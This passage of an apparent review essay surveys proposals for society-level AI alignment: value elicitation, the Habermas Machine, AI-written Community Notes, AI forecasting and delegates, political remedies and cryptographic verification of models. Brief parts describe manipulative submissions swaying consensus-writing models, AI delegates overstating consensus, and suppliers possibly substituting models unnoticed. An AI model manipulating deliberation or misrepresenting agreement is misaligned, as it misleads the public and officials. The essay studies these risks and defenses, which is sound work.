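A thick model needs a definition of what counts as a value, and skeptics can object that this commits everyone to somebody's theory of the good life. Edelman and colleagues reply that every method does this. Nobody can ask people to compare all possible outcomes, so researchers have to choose their questions, and the choice depends on what they think matters. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, you might ask when she would tell a painful truth, but you need some idea of what integrity is to know that this is a good question. Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences but not what people can say with them.

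The first reply is convincing, though it only shows that other methods have the same problem. The comparison with grammar is weaker, because the form of a values card affects what people can put on it. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social or political arrangement over another, and their interviewer looks for the personal value behind such statements. Suppose a resident says the city should never sell public land to developers. The interviewer would ask about choices in her own life and might produce a card about noticing places where neighbors meet, which would leave out her view about public land.

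That may be a sensible way to decide how a chatbot should talk to a frightened teenager, but in society-level alignment, people's opinions about who should own, decide and govern are a large part of the subject. A thick model for institutions would need to include these opinions and the reasons behind them, and a fair way to settle remaining disagreements. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method can't resolve conflicts in which one side must lose, and suggest voting as one alternative.

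### Whether better representation changes incentives

A company can know exactly what its users value and still make more money by ignoring it. The market experiment supports this objection, since telling the firms not to collude reduced collusion only a little, while fining them reduced it a lot.

Edelman and colleagues accept that payments have to change as well. They mainly propose an AI intermediary that bargains for thousands of consumers at once. It would pay a company according to how much its customers' lives improved by the customers' own standards. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members stayed fit and lively, not just when they paid their fees. Governments could also tax harmful business more heavily.

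Thick models are useful here because the cost of changing a company's incentives depends on how well the intermediary can measure benefit. Suppose a social media company earns $4 more per user each month from a feed that encourages compulsive scrolling than from one that helps people keep up with friends. The intermediary offers a bonus for each user who seems to benefit. If it detects a benefit for 80% of people with the better feed but also for 40% with the compulsive one, switching feeds raises the company's chance of a bonus by only 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10. If the intermediary's assessment were right 95% of the time for both feeds, about $4.44 would be enough.

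The company would try to influence the assessment. A deeper problem is that the intermediary's bargaining power comes from its customers' money. If AI takes over most work and people lose their incomes, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the intermediary will have little to bargain with. It could help keep companies responsive while people still have money to spend, but it can't replace the leverage they would lose.

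### Whether institutions can have a training loop

Developers can train an AI system because it makes a huge number of attempts, receives a score for each and changes slightly in response. A country cannot try a thousand constitutions, but researchers can already test and revise the rules of institutions made up of AI agents. In a slow and simple version of the training loop, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried a small set of candidate rules, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion and retested the best with a second family of models. They then varied the fines and credits, fixed the final version and collected new data to evaluate it.

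Pierucci and colleagues suggest going further by training new models on the behavior of agents in well-designed institutions. This might make the models more cooperative, but it would not show that the same rules work on people.

Human institutions allow fewer attempts, and each takes longer. Researchers can still compare versions of a procedure that officials use many times a year, such as a planning consultation. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, the group of researchers and policymakers behind the program, argues that misalignment in one layer of society puts pressure on the others, so that all of them have to change at more or less the same time. A city could test a small version of this claim by assigning planning applications at random to four groups:

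| | Ordinary consultation rules | Officers must answer each concern that residents raise |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary AI assistants** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Assistants that first ask residents what matters to them** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Researchers would then use the bus depot measurement to compare how well residents' concerns reached the council in each group. If Group 4 improved by much more than Groups 2 and 3 combined, that would be good evidence for designing AI and institutions together. If Group 2 did as well as Group 4, the city could change its rules without changing the assistants.

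## Fourth proposal: tools for collective knowledge and decision

In that experiment, residents would still write to the council one by one, without finding out what the others had said. The fourth proposal starts with this problem. Its supporters argue that people keep control of their institutions only if they can see what is happening, learn what others think and act together. They therefore count building epistemic tools that help people do this as alignment work on society.

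Part of this proposal is hard to deny, since parents who have never heard of the plan for the bus depot can't object to it, and parents who think nobody else uses the footpath may not bother to. But a tool can inform people without giving them any control, and if informing people were enough, every newspaper and search engine would count as alignment work. A stricter standard would count a tool only if a community that uses it can correct its institutions better than a similar community without it. The studies of these tools mostly measure agreement, ratings or accuracy instead.

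### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Moral graph elicitation collects the values behind people's opinions. The Habermas Machine works on the opinions themselves and tries to write a statement that a divided group can endorse. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how they built it at Google DeepMind and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works like a mediator who talks to each person in private:

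1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predictions as ballots, runs an election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticize the winner in private. The system then repeats the process with their criticisms added.

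The rule for counting the ballots can change which statement wins. Suppose three residents want to keep the footpath and two don't, and the model drafts three nearly identical statements in favor and one against. If only first choices counted, the three supporters might each pick a different draft, and the statement against the footpath would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote in this way. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time, so each draft in favor would beat the one against by three votes to two.

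Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed. An earlier version scored how much each person liked each draft, which may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings prevent this, but Gibbard's theorems imply that people can still sometimes gain by misreporting their views.

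The 2024 paper measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. These were the main results:

| What the researchers compared | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statement and a human mediator's | 439 people in 75 groups | People preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
| The revised statement and the first one | 1,692 people in 349 groups | People preferred the revised one 64% to 68% of the time |
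| Revisions made with and without the group's criticisms | 245 people in 50 groups | People ranked the ones that used the criticisms higher |
| Agreement before and after using the machine | The same 349 groups | Agreement rose by about 8 points |
| Agreement before and after only reading each other's opinions | 372 people in 75 groups | No change |

The comparison with human mediators is less impressive than it sounds because the mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and their groups had no chance to criticize their drafts. When a human's statement won, the group's views converged in a similar way, so the private mediation may explain more of the convergence than the AI does. The clearest practical gain is speed, since the AI takes seconds rather than the several minutes a person needs.

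Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not move. The assembly left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually include, and the machine does not check facts, so a badly informed group could agree on a badly informed statement.

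The machine's treatment of minorities is more promising for the bus depot. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement. That weight rose to 36% in the statement revised after the group's criticisms. A parent who found the footpath missing from the first statement could say so while there was still time to fix it. Residents had no such chance in the consultation described earlier, because the planning office's summary went straight to the council.

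Agreement is a doubtful measure of good deliberation, though. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the results cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model just produced wording everyone could accept. Almost every resident would endorse a statement supporting safe and pleasant streets, but the council would learn nothing from it about the footpath.

A later trial examined the discussion itself. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a controversial policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think, but supplied no arguments. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. A language model scored each message in the discussion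 for qualities such as justification, respect for counterarguments and effort to find agreement.

The groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups, and they gained most when their members disagreed. The improvement is modest, but it is in how people argue, not just whether they agree. The main weakness is that the same model served as chatbot and judge, so it might have favored habits people had picked up from it, though Li and colleagues checked its scores against a second model and human readers.

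Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. A statement from those who do take part could have strong support among them but much less among the wider public.

### Fact-checks that opponents accept

People who deliberate also need some facts in common. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, lets users write short corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain that the pilot version displayed whichever notes had the most helpful ratings, although partisans tended to favor notes from their own side. X then adopted a bridging rule, which rewards notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. In simplified form, it fits this equation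 to the ratings:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, not from questions about their politics, so people who often rate the same notes in opposite ways end up at opposite ends of the scale. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the third term, which is specific to the note, as the note's helpfulness score.

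For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1. Count a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and leave out the first two terms. Everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller group rates note A helpful, while 70% of each group rate note B helpful. Note A would win a simple count by 80 to 70. But its ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Note B's ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant, so B wins under the bridging rule.

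The rule makes it hard for the larger side to win by numbers alone, but a false claim can go uncorrected when one side keeps rejecting the correction. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of 1.76 million notes, more than 90% of which never appeared on a post. That figure is hard to interpret, since many of those notes may have been bad. More worryingly, the Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it studied from the 2026 US midterms.

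X began accepting Community Notes from AI writers in July 2025. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think tank study, counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, more than double the rate for notes by people. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all displayed notes. X's team reports in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers supported 86% growth in displayed notes, and that most of the displayed AI notes were on posts where no person had proposed one.

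The bots and the human writers cover different posts, so this does not show that AI writes better notes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that when raters reached a verdict, they judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, though the rate varied between bots. Both findings can be true if AI notes more often get enough ratings for a verdict. The magazine also cites research in which posts with a visible note received fewer reposts and likes, so extra notes probably slow the spread of some false claims.

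AI has not removed the need for human raters, who are volunteers with limited time. Too many AI-written drafts could overwhelm them. Their ratings also show only that people with different viewpoints accept a note, not that it is true. Acceptance is still valuable for collective control, because a community can act together more easily on facts that its factions all accept.

### What accurate forecasts can tell a council

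People can agree on the facts and still not know what a decision would cause. AI forecasting could help, and it has improved quickly. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest for both people and machines. No AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, their lead was 20 points.

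Good, cheap forecasts would help people who cannot afford consultants. For example, residents could check a developer's claim that 300 apartments won't add much traffic. If a council published its own forecasts, voters could later see how often those forecasts were right.

A perfectly accurate forecaster can still mislead a council about its options. Suppose a safety study of the streets around the depot has an even chance of a good or bad result, and the apartments would not affect accidents. After a good result, the council would have a 90% chance of approving the apartments, and accidents would have a 10% chance of rising. After a bad result, the chance of approval would be 10%, and the chance of accidents rising would be 30%.

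Before the study, a perfect forecaster would put the chance of more accidents at 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12% if the council approves the apartments, and at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28% if it refuses them. The chance is lower with approval only because approval is a sign that the study went well, though the forecasts make it seem that the apartments make the streets safer. To learn the effect of its decision, the council would need forecasts for cases decided by lottery, or some other evidence about causes.

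Metaculus is also limited to scoring forecasters on questions that someone will eventually be able to answer, such as whether the council will approve the apartments by June. To score forecasts of whether residents will lose their influence over the council, people would first have to agree on how to measure influence. And residents can't learn from any forecast how much extra traffic they should accept to keep a footpath.

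### AI delegates for citizens

Most people don't have time to deliberate, rate notes and study forecasts, but an AI delegate could take part for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a public website. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. It can then join debates without the user, write an opinion on their behalf and rank possible group statements.

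The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, but it suggests that agents used the language model's default views when they lacked information about their users.

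Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email invited them to do so. Only 8 of 91 changed an opinion. Even when someone corrected the notes, the opinions the agent had already submitted to other debates did not change.

Delegates can also get some people's views wrong more often than others'. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained six language models on choices that Brazilian volunteers made between policies from the 2022 presidential election. The best model correctly predicted about 77% of the choices made by people outside its training data. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for people without one. Newer models may be more accurate overall, but a higher average would not by itself remove the difference between groups.

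Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion themselves, sending a delegate, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. People preferred delegates to the single AI, but most of them liked joining the discussion best. Delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and joining the discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. But the other participants in the discussion were all AI agents, so the study did not compare delegates with a conversation among people.

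Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. They measured each agent's success by comparing the budget its person wanted with the one the group adopted. If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group gives 25 to each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

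People got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral Large had the least. Every ballot counts the same, but in a city that used such delegates, a resident's influence could depend on which AI model she had and how well she instructed it.

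Delegates may also agree too easily. In an earlier test, Anthis and colleagues found that the agents agreed at the earliest possible round in all 1,000 open-ended discussions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found a similar problem when models replayed real group discussions. A council that relied on delegates might therefore think a dispute was over when residents still disagreed.

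Some participants will try to cheat. Using data from the Habermas Machine experiments, Gudiño-Rosero found that manipulative submissions could sway models that write consensus statements, especially when opinion was evenly divided. A combination of defenses substantially reduced their influence. People also have the most reason to cheat when a vote is close, so a public system would need regular testing against new attacks.

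### Who runs the tools and who gains from them

An organization that runs an epistemic tool can shape it to serve its own purposes. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X owns the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. X therefore runs the website, sets the rating rule and supplies the main note writers. The Straits Times reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promoted some of the election claims that received no note.

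Human raters still decide which notes appear, and X publishes the ratings and the scoring code. Researchers can therefore recalculate the scores and see who is writing the notes, as R Street did. This openness makes abuse easier to detect, but it doesn't let users change the rules. A city that ran its own deliberation tool would have similar power over the process. If it asked residents how to redevelop the depot, but never whether to, even a perfectly fair tool would produce a statement in favor of redevelopment.

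Another objection is that the tools also help people who are already powerful. A model that predicts which statements residents will endorse could help a property developer word an unpopular plan so that they accept it. The developer could also forecast which objections would fail and ignore them. Gudiño-Rosero chose to model political parties instead of individual politicians partly because others could use a politician's digital double to manipulate that person.

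But the two sides may not benefit equally. The developer already knows what it wants and can act alone, while hundreds of parents have to find one another and agree on a demand. A tool that makes this easier could help the parents more, if they have access to it and can trust the company that runs it. Nobody has shown which side gains more, and the answer probably varies from tool to tool.

Better knowledge also may not change decisions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the example of the United States, which took 20 years to reform its system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in many rounds of consultation, and the new formula weighed ten factors instead of relying mainly on waiting time and expected years of life. AI might have sped up the consultation, but someone with authority would still have had to adopt the result, and that depends on political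 will.

Weinberg (2026), of the foreign policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, doubts that democratic institutions can currently govern AI-assisted deliberation well. Gradual disempowerment would make this harder by giving officials less reason to act on what people learn.

### Keeping language models at arm's length

Lazar and Manuali (2024) hold that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions but can still strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. *Position*, which advocates AI-assisted deliberation, adopts this view and opposes having machines do the work of citizens. It argues that deliberation is valuable partly because it changes participants, who may come to understand their opponents or revise their own opinions.

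The evidence on delegates supports this. Participants in the budget study changed their views more when they joined the discussion themselves. Hardly any Habermolt users checked what their agents had said for them, and a right to correct an agent offers little protection if people don't use it.

But if the rule keeps a parent with two jobs from using a delegate, that parent may not participate at all. Anthis and colleagues suggest that delegates should amplify what people say instead of replacing them. This would fit Lazar and Manuali's view if human decision-makers treated the delegate's contribution as only one piece of evidence.

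The point at which a formal decision begins is also unclear. If councillors read only an AI summary of the letters they receive, a language model has already selected the objections they will consider, even though their office seems to respect the rule because they still vote. The council could limit the model's influence on the decision by publishing the summary before the vote and giving residents time to point out what is missing.

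## The view that the remedy is political rather than technical

A council could publish the AI summary of its consultation before it votes, but it doesn't have to. If its leaders have already promised the site to the developer, they gain little by inviting residents to point out what the summary missed. All four proposals face this problem, because a tool helps only if someone with the power to use it chooses to, and that person is often the one it would constrain.

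Some people conclude that alignment research is the wrong response to a real danger. They accept that obedient AI could leave people with less control over their institutions, but they argue for a political remedy in three steps:

1. Institutions fail people mainly because those who run them gain from the failure, or lose nothing by it.
2. A tool does not change what those people gain or lose unless someone with power adopts it.
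3. Effort should therefore go into laws, competition policy and institutional reform, which can bind people who would never adopt the tool voluntarily.

The market experiment described earlier supports the first step, since fines worked much better than a written ban. The third step is less secure, because somebody has to adopt a law too. Council leaders who would refuse a tool would also vote against a local rule that required it. A national parliament could overrule them, and voters could replace the parliament, but gradual disempowerment would weaken that kind of pressure, so the political remedy works best if people use it early.

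### Alignment as a job that never ends

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the broadest case against relying on alignment. Großmann first argues that alignment is not well defined, because people disagree about values, their behavior is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly because of AI. For example, if years of talking to chatbots made people comfortable with AI making public decisions, an AI that made those decisions would be aligned with values that AI had helped create.

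Researchers also cannot define misalignment by the results of a system's actions. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have done what its users wanted, so it would be odd to call it misaligned because language models caused harm decades later.

The second claim is that nobody can guarantee alignment, even if people agree on a target. Großmann cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general AI system, whether it will always meet a given alignment requirement. Training relies on a limited number of examples, and monitoring misses some failures. Even rare failures add up, since a system that fails once in a million requests will fail about 100 times a day if it handles 100 million requests a day.

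The third claim is that aligned systems can still do harm together or through their surroundings. Predictive policing software sends more officers to an area, the officers observe more crime there, and the software then sends even more officers. This feedback loop can escalate even if the officers record crime accurately. Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than the agents did alone, and concludes that "alignment does not compose", meaning that people have to establish it again at every level.

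The second claim gives the least support to the political view. Großmann accepts that the proofs concern the worst case and that narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions. The four tests require results that carry over to new cases, not a guarantee, and no law comes with a guarantee either. The first claim is a problem for Großmann's own remedy, which is to make society more resilient and continuously monitor how AI affects it. Whoever monitors these effects must decide which ones count as harm, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about alignment.

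The third claim is the most convincing, but it is also the main reason to widen the target of alignment research. Großmann replies that widening the target only moves the problem, because a well-behaved group of AI systems could still damage the institutions around it. This risk is a good reason to study the institutions as well.

Großmann's recommendations mix politics and engineering. If AI agents start to overwhelm a public submission system, Großmann wants their developers to work directly with the office that runs it. People who deploy agents should remain identifiable and accountable, and researchers should simulate how competition between agents undermines alignment. Großmann says technical alignment should complement political measures, so the paper is mostly an argument against the belief that someone could solve alignment once and then stop worrying.

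Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reach a similar conclusion after several years of building a system of AI agents that estimates what companies are worth. They want legislation and company self-monitoring instead of hard guarantees from the technology. Relying on companies to monitor themselves fits badly with the argument about power.

### Governing AI as a normal technology

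In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society at the speed at which people and organizations change, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They restate this thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In their view, AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so people have many chances to intervene between development and deployment. They also think many of the limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

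Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a criminal. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training therefore protect people better than a model trained to refuse. The padded letters about the bus depot pose the same problem. The assistant receives one resident's request for a strong objection, and only the council receives the hundreds of letters that all mention flood risk.

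*AI as Normal Technology* attributes rising inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding mainly to people and organizations that use AI to advance their own interests, so making AI more loyal to those users would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep working. They would protect the free press and labor markets, require companies to report harmful incidents, shield whistleblowers, promote competition and spread authority among several regulators. They also want AI to be controlled at the lowest level possible, by users and local organizations, which is close to the goal of collective human control.

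Governments have done little of this. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that "we are not great at normal policymaking". Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete US federal action, even on transparency and auditing, which people with very different views of AI support. They still prefer to repair the ordinary process. They worry about measures that act before anyone has shown harm, restrict people who did not cause it or bypass normal lawmaking, because governments may keep such powers and extend them to the next technology.

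In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and alignment as only one part of the defenses against AI's risks.

Kulveit and colleagues would object that this relies on the institutions that AI may detach from people. Much depends on how quickly AI is adopted. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the rate of adoption as a key figure to watch. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Gradual disempowerment does not require such a break, so slow adoption would only give people more time to reform their institutions.

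### Letting outsiders realign a company's model

Greenblatt proposes a more specific law. The first of his three preferred remedies in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* is mandatory interoperability, which would make AI companies let outsiders change how their models behave. The main method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. It would work like this:

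1. A law or industry norm requires each company to provide all the access that alignment methods need. Outsiders could adjust the whole model, choose what the training rewards and attach tools that read its internal states.
2. Independent inspectors check that the company has not tampered with this access. Alternatively, the company gives a copy of the model to secure third parties, which provide the access themselves.
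3. Other firms compete to sell versions that serve their users better.
4. A separate safeguard blocks catastrophic uses, such as help with biological weapons. Beyond that, the company cannot use its terms of service to control what outsiders build.

In the city example, a tenants' group could hire one of these firms to train an assistant that looks after residents' interests, rather than trusting the AI company to do it. Greenblatt compares the idea to rules that separate telephone networks from the services that run on them, and to Chromium, the shared code beneath many web browsers. He hopes it would bring much of the competition that freely downloadable models would, without letting anyone download a dangerous one. The AI companies could still make roughly as much money.

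One commenter doubted that access to fine-tuning would do much about concentrated power, because that power comes from the companies' profits and the more advanced models they keep to themselves. Another replied that firms selling retrained versions could capture some of the profits, and that the public could safely use models too dangerous to release openly. A third was skeptical of the personal advisers that Greenblatt wants to build on this access. This commenter worried that a government could impose a reasonable-sounding rule that every adviser put the law above its user's wishes, and then rewrite the law. The commenter also asked what an adviser could do for a worker who has nothing left to bargain with.

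Greenblatt thinks campaigning for redistribution and democracy is good but probably achieves less for the effort at the moment. The law he proposes would also create technical work, because inspectors would need ways to detect tampering, and the safeguard against weapons would have to work without giving the company back its control. David Bau, whose project Greenblatt mentions as a similar effort, combines politics and engineering in the Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI*. It calls for both research on how to understand and fix models and a culture in which people expect to have power over them.

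### Who chooses how a model is aligned

Mandatory interoperability would give more people a say in decisions that a few companies now make privately. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists these decisions. When a company trains a model on human feedback, it chooses who gives the feedback, what instructions they receive, whether AI replaces some of them and what happens when they disagree. When it writes principles for a model, it decides which laws and ethical ideas to draw on. When it assesses risks, it decides which harms to prioritize and whom to consult.

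Structural transparency means making these decisions visible, along with the pressures behind them and the resulting system's effects on other institutions. Sarkar and Faik use institutional logics, a theory from organizational research that markets, professions, states and communities each have their own standards for what counts as a reasonable decision. Someone following a market logic might justify an AI tutor by its effect on student recruitment, while someone following a professional logic might justify it by whether it teaches well.

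An analyst first identifies which logics guide the decisions, then asks whether a secondary logic, such as ethics, really guides the organization (a hybrid) or only supplies persuasive language (a hijacked logic). In a hybrid, the secondary logic lasts, affects core practices and comes with a credible way to settle conflicts. The analyst then traces how the system could disrupt other institutions and how the organization responds to outside pressure, and finally lists the harms that nothing counteracts.

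Sarkar and Faik illustrate this with an invented case. A university buys an AI tutor that a vendor trained on past conversations between students and tutors. The university publicly describes the tool as a complement to human tutors, but in internal documents it anticipates savings on graduate students' labor. Sarkar and Faik classify the professional and market logics as a hybrid. They conclude that the professors on the oversight committee can protect teaching standards, but nothing protects the graduate students' jobs or their rights over the data.

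The conclusion about harms is useful, but the classification is doubtful. The contract's length is part of the evidence for a hybrid, but it shows only that the deal will last, not that concern for teaching will. The gap between the public statement and the internal documents looks more like a hijacked logic. Researchers could test the method by giving the same documents to several analysts and checking whether they agree. Sarkar and Faik have not yet applied it to a real case, and the graduate students would still need someone with the power to act on its findings.

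### Political options that depend on technology

Advocates of technical work can reply that the second step of the political argument is too strong, because people sometimes adopt a tool against the wishes of the powerful. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government tried to restrict encryption software by imposing export controls, proposing guaranteed access to private messages and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Because the software existed before the political dispute was settled, people had something to defend, though they needed the courts to keep it.

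Technology can also make a law enforceable. Suppose parliament requires councils to use a politically neutral AI model to summarize consultations. Complete neutrality may be unattainable, and Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* calls for research on approximations to it. Even if experts approved a model, residents couldn't tell whether the council's supplier had used it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem. Existing cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer can take hundreds of seconds per query. The paper's method reduces this to milliseconds, but its proofs are somewhat larger.

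They also describe a method in which two competing suppliers run the same model and, if their answers differ, a referee finds out which is right. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. If each round halved the part in dispute, 20 rounds would be enough for a million steps. None of these methods shows that the approved model is neutral. The faster proofs also rely on models that behave differently leaving different internal traces, so it is unclear whether they would catch a slight political tilt. But without some such proof, enforcing the law would depend on trusting the supplier.

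The same applies to disclosure. A company may refuse to let regulators inspect its training because an inspection would reveal trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which the company hands over a record of the training, a data center that both sides trust reruns a small section, and the inspectors learn only whether the results match. The main difficulty is building chips that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes secure hardware as promising for such checks, but reports that one cryptographic alternative still required an enormous amount of computation in early 2025 and did not hide a model's design.

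*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that simpler methods, such as placing staff with limited outside contact inside the data center, could work sooner but would require more political will. Better tools can therefore reduce the political will an agreement needs, and governments that badly want one can manage with worse tools. Torr, Morse and Trager (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism*, argue that mainstream machine learning research pays too little attention to safeguards such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

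Evidence of harm also helps the case for reform. *AI as Normal Technology* discusses why regulators made cars safer but have been slow to deal with social media. One reason is that people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, while researchers still dispute what harm social media causes. If a city could show that residents' concerns reached the council less often after it adopted AI summaries, campaigners for reform would have a stronger case.

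### Whether tools or reform come first

Scully (2026) argues in *On Reverse Alignment* for starting with institutions, because the benefits of a new technology appear only once the organizations and governments around it adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electronic signatures, which businesses trusted more after a US law in 2000 made them valid.

In his reply to Greenblatt, Laine says he would start with the tools. He expects governments to be slow to try new ways of coordinating, and thinks a record of success elsewhere would help persuade them. Another commenter applied this argument to proposals to ban dangerous AI. This commenter thinks the main obstacle is getting the parties to agree, and the most likely way to overcome it is AI that helps people coordinate.

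The answer depends on who has to adopt the tool.

| Tool | Who has to adopt it | What a law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messages | People who want privacy | Protection against a ban |
| An assistant retrained for residents | An AI company, then residents | A duty to give outsiders access |
| Proof of which model wrote a summary | The council and its supplier | A duty to provide the proof |
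| Private checks on training | AI companies and governments | An agreement to verify |

Encryption could spread ahead of legislation because the people who benefited could adopt it themselves. The other tools need the cooperation of an organization that may not want them, so the case for a political remedy is much stronger for those tools. Even so, a legislature cannot sensibly require a proof that takes several minutes per answer, which is a reason to develop the tool before passing the law.

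PlanAI saves officers time, but a tool that showed residents which of their concerns the council had ignored would not. Researchers could study adoption directly by offering both tools free to a few hundred councils and requiring a random half to publish a reply to each concern that residents raise. If councils in both groups adopted PlanAI but only those required to reply adopted the second tool, that would be good evidence that reform has to come first.

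## Whether tests of single models predict effects on populations

A trial with a few hundred councils would take a year or more, and by the time it ended the councils would be using newer models. AI companies can test a new model in days or weeks. If those tests could predict how the model would affect planning consultations, researchers could skip most such trials, and society-level alignment would need few methods of its own.

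The tests would have to predict population-level effects, which arise when many people and organizations use AI at once and need not appear in any single use. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it. A model could pass its own tests and still have bad effects on a population for at least five reasons. Agents that behave well individually can cause harm as a group. Text that takes little effort to produce can overwhelm an office. A model used by many people can lead them into the same mistake. AI output can become the example that later systems follow, and a small change can push an institution past its limit.

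### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved group

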